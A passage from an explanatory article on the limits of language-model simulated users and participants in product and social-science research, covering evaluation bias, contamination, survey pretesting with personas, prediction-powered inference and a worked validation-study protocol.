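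Excluding people who left the first summary unchanged also biased the results towards improvement. An unchanged summary gets a perfect score, so the rule removed perfect scores at the start but kept them at the end. When Gröner and Chiou put those 16 people back, rolling preferences was still the only method with a significant improvement. They report a p-value of 0.002, but their test statistic implies about 0.02.

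The two experiments also made slightly different comparisons. The simulation compared each method with the baseline, while the human analysis compared each group's first and last summaries. A significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

The study provides better evidence about how people and GPT-4o edit. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's edited summaries averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o's style was also more extreme and more consistent, which makes it easier to learn. Because the same model wrote and edited the summaries, the system only had to learn preferences it could easily express, so the simulation may mainly have shown that GPT-4o can adapt to its own edits.

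### Tuning a product to a cooperative customer

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of an assistant. Version A asks for all the details at once and completes 90% of requests from customers who answer fully, but only 40% from those who are vague or impatient. Version B asks one short question at a time and completes 80% and 70%. A simulator that always answers fully would favour A, by 90% to 80%. If 40% of real customers are vague or impatient, the actual success rates are

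$$A:\ 0.6\times90\%+0.4\times40\%=70\%\qquad B:\ 0.6\times80\%+0.4\times70\%=76\%$$

and the company has launched the worse version.

Simulated users can also hide an assistant's poor work. In one of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant delivered the image files, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, a real user complained that a program was "not updating", while the simulated user found the mistake in the code and explained how to fix it, which would make the assistant seem better at debugging than it is.

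The risk increases when developers also train an assistant on simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. One copy practised with a model told to role-play a person. Training raised this copy's average score in conversations with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people do writing tasks, choosing at each turn between replies from two of the assistants. People chose this copy over the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

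Another copy was trained in conversations with a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots. People preferred that assistant to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. The gain is modest, and the study used only a small assistant and writing tasks, but the result is direct evidence that a more realistic simulated user can lead to a better assistant.

This seems to conflict with the Sim2Real study, in which four small models fine-tuned to imitate people scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the USI. The tasks may explain the difference. A τ-bench customer has to follow a long, exact instruction, and Zhou and colleagues think the models scored poorly because they couldn't do this. In open conversation, sounding like a real user probably matters more than keeping track of details such as an order number.

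### Less cooperative simulated users

The simplest way to make a simulated user more difficult is to change its instructions. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) modifies a simulator like τ-bench's so that some users wander off the subject and expect the assistant to respond, while others get angry about failures and delays. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests assistants with emotional users in ten kinds of service, and lists only two of 11 earlier benchmarks as including emotional behaviour. Such users can reveal weaknesses, such as an assistant forgetting the request after a complaint. But to estimate how often an assistant will fail, a company also needs to know how many of its customers behave this way.

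Changing a simulator's instructions had mixed results when checked against human data. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the model expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.18 to 0.29. More than half of the fall in USI came from D4, where small differences in rare behaviour have a large effect on the score, so the rise in ECE is stronger evidence that the prompt made the simulation worse.

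When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customers to use polite words sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose slightly for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Each task was simulated only five times, so some of these changes could be due to chance. A company could not use these results to predict which instruction would help with its own customers.

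Suh and colleagues gave their role-player random traits, such as impatience, and began its conversations with real users' opening messages. On WildBench, where other language models judge responses to real chatbot requests, an assistant trained with this role-player beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for plain role-play and 68.4% for the simulator fine-tuned on human messages. The study with people didn't include the assistant trained with random traits, so its advantage over plain role-play hasn't been tested with people. Using a larger model brought a significant gain for the fine-tuned simulator but not for the role-player.

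According to *RealUserSim*, written instructions go wrong partly because models exaggerate them, and different models do so to very different degrees. It instead extracts 7,275 behaviour profiles from more than 14,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Profiles like these should give a more realistic mix of users, but people chatting with a general assistant may not write like customers trying to get a refund. A company with its own support logs could easily check this, for example by comparing how often real and simulated customers give an order number in their first message.

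## Combining simulated and human data in one study

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for using simulated and human data. Under "validate then simulate", researchers show that a simulation matched people in earlier studies, then use it alone in a new one. Under "simulate then validate", they use simulation to choose ideas or improve a study, but draw conclusions only from people. Under statistical calibration, they collect both kinds of data in the same study and use the human answers to estimate and remove the simulation's error. Hullman and colleagues think the first strategy cannot support conclusions about people, the second suits exploration, and the third can support conclusions about people.

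### Why a past match is not enough

The largest test of the first strategy is the replication mentioned earlier. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 text-based experiments from psychology and management journals with language models as the participants. In the final version, which used three models, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, as when a redesign helps new customers but slows down regular ones. Where the human studies had found no significant effect, the simulations found one in 68% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

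In an earlier version of the study, which used only GPT-4, the simulation found a significant effect in 76% of cases where the human data showed a significant main effect and in 72% of cases where they showed a null result. If 20 of 100 design changes really affected people, a simulation with these rates would report a significant effect for about 15 of those 20 and 57 of the other 80. Only 21% of its positive results would be real, compared with 20% if the changes were chosen at random.

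This is probably too pessimistic, because some of the original null results must have come from human studies that were too small to detect a real effect. Cui and colleagues also used 1.5 times as many simulated participants as the original studies had people, which makes small differences easier to detect. But a team using simulated users would probably run even more, since they cost so little.

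Some of the successful replications may also have come from memorisation. If a model's training data include a study or a discussion of it, the model may reproduce the result without being able to predict a new one, a problem known as data contamination or training leakage. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for details of several of the articles, and it could not supply them. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model could learn a finding from an abstract or a news story without being able to recite the article. Memorisation would also explain why Peng and colleagues' digital twins reproduced the default effect only in a famous experiment. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on new scenarios.

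Published tests also become less useful once models have been trained on them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trained a model on 63 of the studies in Cui and colleagues' dataset. If that model does well on those 63, it may only be reproducing its training data.

Disagreement between models and people is just as informative if the models saw the study material in training (contamination). *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with people who had read the same comments on a topic. The comments were public, so the models might have seen them in training. That should have made the models' answers more like people's, but the two often differed significantly.

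Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, recommend testing a model only on material published after its training data end. But a model that was not trained on the material can still get a comparison of two pages wrong if it overestimates the result for one and underestimates it for the other.

Confidence intervals do not account for the bias that a model's labeling errors introduce. In the demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, 90% of the model's labels were accurate, but the 95% intervals for the estimated relationship contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Adding more simulated users would narrow the intervals without moving them closer to the true value.

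A team could rule out such an error only by collecting human ratings of both new pages, which would make the simulation largely unnecessary. This is the main reason a past match between simulated and human data does not justify replacing people in a new study.

Hullman and colleagues set a standard for scientific conclusions that is stricter than many design decisions require. A team choosing between two icons may reasonably rely on a simulation that has often made correct predictions about icons, but it should treat the result as a forecast, not as a study of its users.

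### Simulating before people take part

The second strategy is safer because people still provide the final evidence, but a poor simulation may lead the team to test the wrong ideas. Statistical significance is a bad way to choose which ideas to pursue, given the false positives above. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better, but mostly for large effects. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations of 12 causal effects in social situations such as bargaining over a mug. The simulations got the direction right for ten, and the two mistakes were among the smaller effects.

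Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, use simulated participants for a purpose that doesn't depend on the participants' answers. Their tool, UnexpectedParrots, helps researchers find survey questions that people could interpret in different ways. The researcher submits a draft questionnaire and a description of the target population. The tool generates 50 personas, writing their life stories without reference to the study, and has the open model GLM-5.2 answer each question as each persona.

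GLM-5.2's reasoning is visible, so a second model can compare how the personas interpreted a question. The second model then lists faults in the questions and "missed opportunities", which are topics the study omits but perhaps should include. The researcher decides which points to accept, and the tool drafts a revision.

One draft question asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content online in the past 30 days. A persona that knew little about AI answered "Not sure" because it would not recognise such content, and one that knew a lot answered "Often" because it would be good at spotting it. Both answers depended on how well the persona thought it could detect AI content, but the researcher wanted to know how much people had seen. A revised version asked about content that people "believed" was AI-generated, which they can report.

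If a question has two reasonable interpretations, the researcher should reword it, even if neither of the personas that produced them resembles a real person.

Hazra and colleagues compared UnexpectedParrots with two alternatives on a survey about AI-generated misinformation. In the first, six people took the survey and were asked to criticise its questions. In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the survey without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated each criticism from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (essential). The average rating was 2.44 for UnexpectedParrots, 2.31 for Claude alone and 1.53 for the six people. The difference between the two AI methods was not significant, but UnexpectedParrots found 49 important faults that Claude alone missed, and missed 11 that Claude alone found.

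The simulation may not account for all of those extra faults. UnexpectedParrots used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write its criticisms and gave it a list of known survey errors. It also reported 82 faults, compared with 34 from Claude alone. The comparison put the human pilot at a disadvantage too, because it asked ordinary participants to act as survey experts. A researcher who watched them answer and asked what each question meant to them would probably have learned more.

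Better evidence comes from a researcher who studies women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia. Her survey asked women who had said they owned no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. A simulated participant chose "No" because it was the closest answer available. The researcher had already found and fixed the same fault during fieldwork, so the tool had detected a problem that affected real respondents.

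She was one of 12 researchers who tried the tool on their own studies. They lowered the severity ratings of 199 of its criticisms and raised only 51, so the tool seems to exaggerate how serious the problems are. Of the 11 who answered a question about time, four thought the tool had saved time and five thought using it had taken longer than reviewing the study themselves. One researcher said that the simulated Indians seemed to come from the 1980s, but still found the criticisms very useful.

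The researchers did not test whether the revised questionnaires produced better data. A team could test this by randomly assigning people to the old or new wording and asking them to explain their answers. It should also pilot the questions that the tool did not criticise, since all 50 personas might have missed the same problem.

### Correcting a simulated average

Statistical calibration allows simulated answers to contribute to the final result. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies PPI to studies that combine people with language models, treating human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra information that may or may not be useful.

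Suppose a shop wants to know how easy its customers would find a new page, on a scale from 1 to 7. It recruits $n=200$ customers at random, and each gives a rating $Y_i$. A language model predicts each of these ratings from the customer's profile, giving $f_i$. The model also predicts ratings $\tilde f_j$ for $N=10{,}000$ other customers, who do not take part. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives digital-twin surveys as an example of this kind of pairing.

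The true average rating equals the average prediction plus the average error, however bad the predictions are:

$$E[Y]=E[f]+E[Y-f]$$

The shop can estimate the first part from the 10,000 predictions and the second from the 200 pairs:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

If the 10,000 predictions average 5.6, the people's ratings average 4.9 and the predictions for those same people average 5.5, the estimate is

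$$5.6+(4.9-5.5)=5.0$$

Writing the same sum as $4.9+(5.6-5.5)$ makes the simulation's contribution easier to see. The model predicts that customers in general would rate the page 0.1 points higher than the 200 who took part, so the estimate rises from 4.9 to 5.0. The model's ratings are 0.6 points too high, but this error affects both the 5.6 and the 5.5, so it cancels out.

If the model is bad at telling customers apart, that 0.1 is mostly noise. A newer version of the method therefore multiplies it by a tuning weight, $\lambda$:

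$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\left(\bar f_N-\bar f_n\right)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human rating, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average predictions for the 10,000 and the 200. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate as

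$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac1N+\frac1n\right)-\frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the human and simulated ratings, and $\text{Cov}(Y,f)$ measures how far they rise and fall together. The weight that makes the variance smallest is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_f^2}$$

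Putting this weight into the variance formula, and writing $\rho$ for the correlation between human and simulated ratings, gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

With unlimited simulated data, the fraction $N/(n+N)$ approaches 1. People alone would give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so the combined data are as precise as a larger human sample of

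$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

### How much the simulation adds

The table shows how many human answers the combined data would be worth if a study had 200 people and unlimited simulated data. The middle column assumes that human and simulated ratings are equally spread out.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Worth with a weight of 1 | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
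| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.2 for digital twins. At that correlation, unlimited simulated data would add the equivalent of only eight people, and giving the simulation full weight would be worse than ignoring it. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight would add the equivalent of 67 people but narrow the confidence interval by only about 13%.

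The correlation in these formulas is between people's answers to a single question and those of their own simulated counterparts. High correlations between different questions do not help. A mega-persona gives no individual answers to pair with people's. Individual personas do, but after variance collapse their answers contain almost no information about how people differ.

Generating more simulated data soon adds little. With 200 people and a correlation of 0.5, adding 1,000 simulated answers makes the data as informative as data from 253 people. Adding 10,000 raises that to 265, and the limit is 267 however many are added.

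Actual gains have been small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues report that the combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above. They also cite a gain of at most 14% when the approach was applied to two large surveys with 100 human answers each. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain from the tuned method when human and model preferences were weakly correlated. The paper's own method did better by learning which comparisons the model tended to judge as people did.

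*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works through an experiment with a budget of $5,000, where each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The software recommends 970 people and predictions for another 7,500 simulated participants. This design would be as precise as a study of about 1,900 people, although the budget would pay for only 1,000. But the example uses invented data, in which predictions and human responses have correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. With a correlation of 0.2, the best split of the same budget for estimating an average would be only as precise as a study of about 1,020 people.

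A comparison of two designs needs human ratings of both, because the simulation's error may differ between them. If each person rates both designs, the relevant correlation is between the human and simulated differences in each person's two ratings. A simulation could predict the ratings of each design quite well by identifying people who rate everything highly. It might still be unable to predict which design each person prefers, in which case it would add nothing to the comparison.

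### What the correction assumes

PPI does not assume that the simulated answers are accurate, but it does require the following:

- The people who take part and the profiles in the larger simulated pool must come from the same population, unless the team can correct for known differences. If the 200 people are newsletter subscribers and the 10,000 profiles represent all customers, the correction may be wrong.
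- The same model, prompt and settings must produce both sets of predictions. Switching to a cheaper model for the 10,000 would add an error that the 200 pairs could not reveal.
- The team must not have used the 200 people's answers to train the model or choose its prompt, because the measured error would then be too small.
- The human sample must be large enough for the usual confidence intervals to work.

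The model may have seen the survey question before, which can make a past match with human data misleading. Here, though, the team measures the model's error on the question the study is meant to answer.

These methods remove bias on average over many studies, so a single estimate can still be wrong. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a team with enough human data to measure the simulation's error would be just as satisfied using the human data alone. At a correlation of 0.2, it probably would. These methods make more sense when each human answer is expensive and the team needs a precise estimate from hundreds of people.

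### Small usability samples and interviews

The best weight depends on a correlation that the team has to estimate from its own participants. With eight people, one unusual person can change that estimate a great deal. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the tuned method does better than human data alone. For normally distributed data and an unlimited supply of predictions, the correlation must satisfy

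$$\rho>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With eight participants, the correlation must be above 0.41 to help. A correlation of 0.2 helps only with more than 27 participants. Using the same participants to choose the weight and calculate the result also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. The standard solution is to split the sample, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves. But this raises the minimum correlation for eight participants to 0.71, and a correlation of 0.2 then helps only with more than 54.

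The main problem is that a small usability test is not meant to produce an average, and even a high correlation between simulated and human results would not change that. The test's most useful result may be that one person mistook a banner for a link. A team cannot calculate an error by subtracting a simulated session from that observation, and the observation would be valuable even if no simulated user made the same mistake.

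Interviews fit the method badly for similar reasons. An interviewer asks each person different follow-up questions, so there may be no matching simulated answer. A team could turn the interviews into numbers, for example by recording whether each person mentioned price, but that would leave out what they said about it. With 12 interviews, the margin of error for the percentage who mentioned price could be 28 points. Even if the team knew the best weight, a correlation of 0.5 would only reduce that to about 25 points.

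### A validation study for a design team

A team can find out whether a simulation is good enough for a particular decision that it makes repeatedly. For example, a furniture shop redesigning its website might plan 60 first-click tests of menu labels and want to know whether simulated users could replace most of them.

1. Fix the decision and the tolerable error. The shop will reword a label if fewer than 70% of people click it first. It decides in advance that the simulated percentage may be wrong by up to ten points, which it can check with an equivalence test, and that the simulation must lead to the right decision for at least 17 of 20 labels.

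2. Choose fresh tasks. The new pages are unpublished, so the model cannot have seen them or their results. The shop draws 20 of the 60 tasks at random for the test. Hullman and colleagues explain that random sampling from a defined set allows a team to estimate accuracy for the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of it. The estimate would not apply to next year's redesign. If a team has to use published studies, it can ask the model to recall their results, as *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) did. That paper flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the model's answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect. A model that fails to recall a result could still have been influenced by it.

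3. Save the model version, prompts and settings before looking at any human results. Ludwig and colleagues found that changing the model or the wording of a prompt could change the size, direction and significance of an estimate. The shop should therefore choose its prompt using older tests, not the 20 new ones. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) also recommends writing down how to process the output, which answers count as invalid and how many invalid answers would disqualify a model. Its stricter proposal is to commit to testing a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can adjust the prompts until that model gives the desired result.

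4. Collect human data and estimate the human ceiling. If 200 people each do ten of the 20 tasks, every task gets 100 responses. The shop can estimate the ceiling by comparing random halves of these. It should also identify the near ties. If 72% of all customers would click a label, a sample of 100 would still fall below the 70% limit nearly three times in ten, so a disagreement about that label is weak evidence against the simulation.

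5. Test against a simple baseline. If people's clicks show that 14 of the 20 labels should stay, a rule of never changing a label is right 14 times. A simulation that is right 15 times has added almost nothing. Designers' own guesses are another useful comparison. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) suggests asking how much human data a conventional statistical model would need to predict as well as the language model. The shop could use a simpler version of this idea and check how many participants would give equally accurate percentages. If the answer is ten, it could just test each label with ten people.

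6. Report failures. The report should list every label the simulation got wrong, along with invalid answers and abandoned prompts. It should separate confusing labels that the simulation passed from good labels that it rejected, because the first kind of mistake reaches customers. It should also give the uncertainty. Seventeen correct decisions out of 20 is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%.

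7. Repeat the test after a model change. A newer model is not always a better simulator, as Benomar and colleagues found when they changed models in their A/B tests. The shop can reuse its 20 tasks if it has kept the results private and has not used them to improve its prompts. Otherwise, it needs new ones.

Testing the other 40 labels with people would take about 400 participants at the same rate of ten tasks each. The validation study uses 200, so it saves money only if the simulation passes and the shop can keep using the same model until the redesign is finished.
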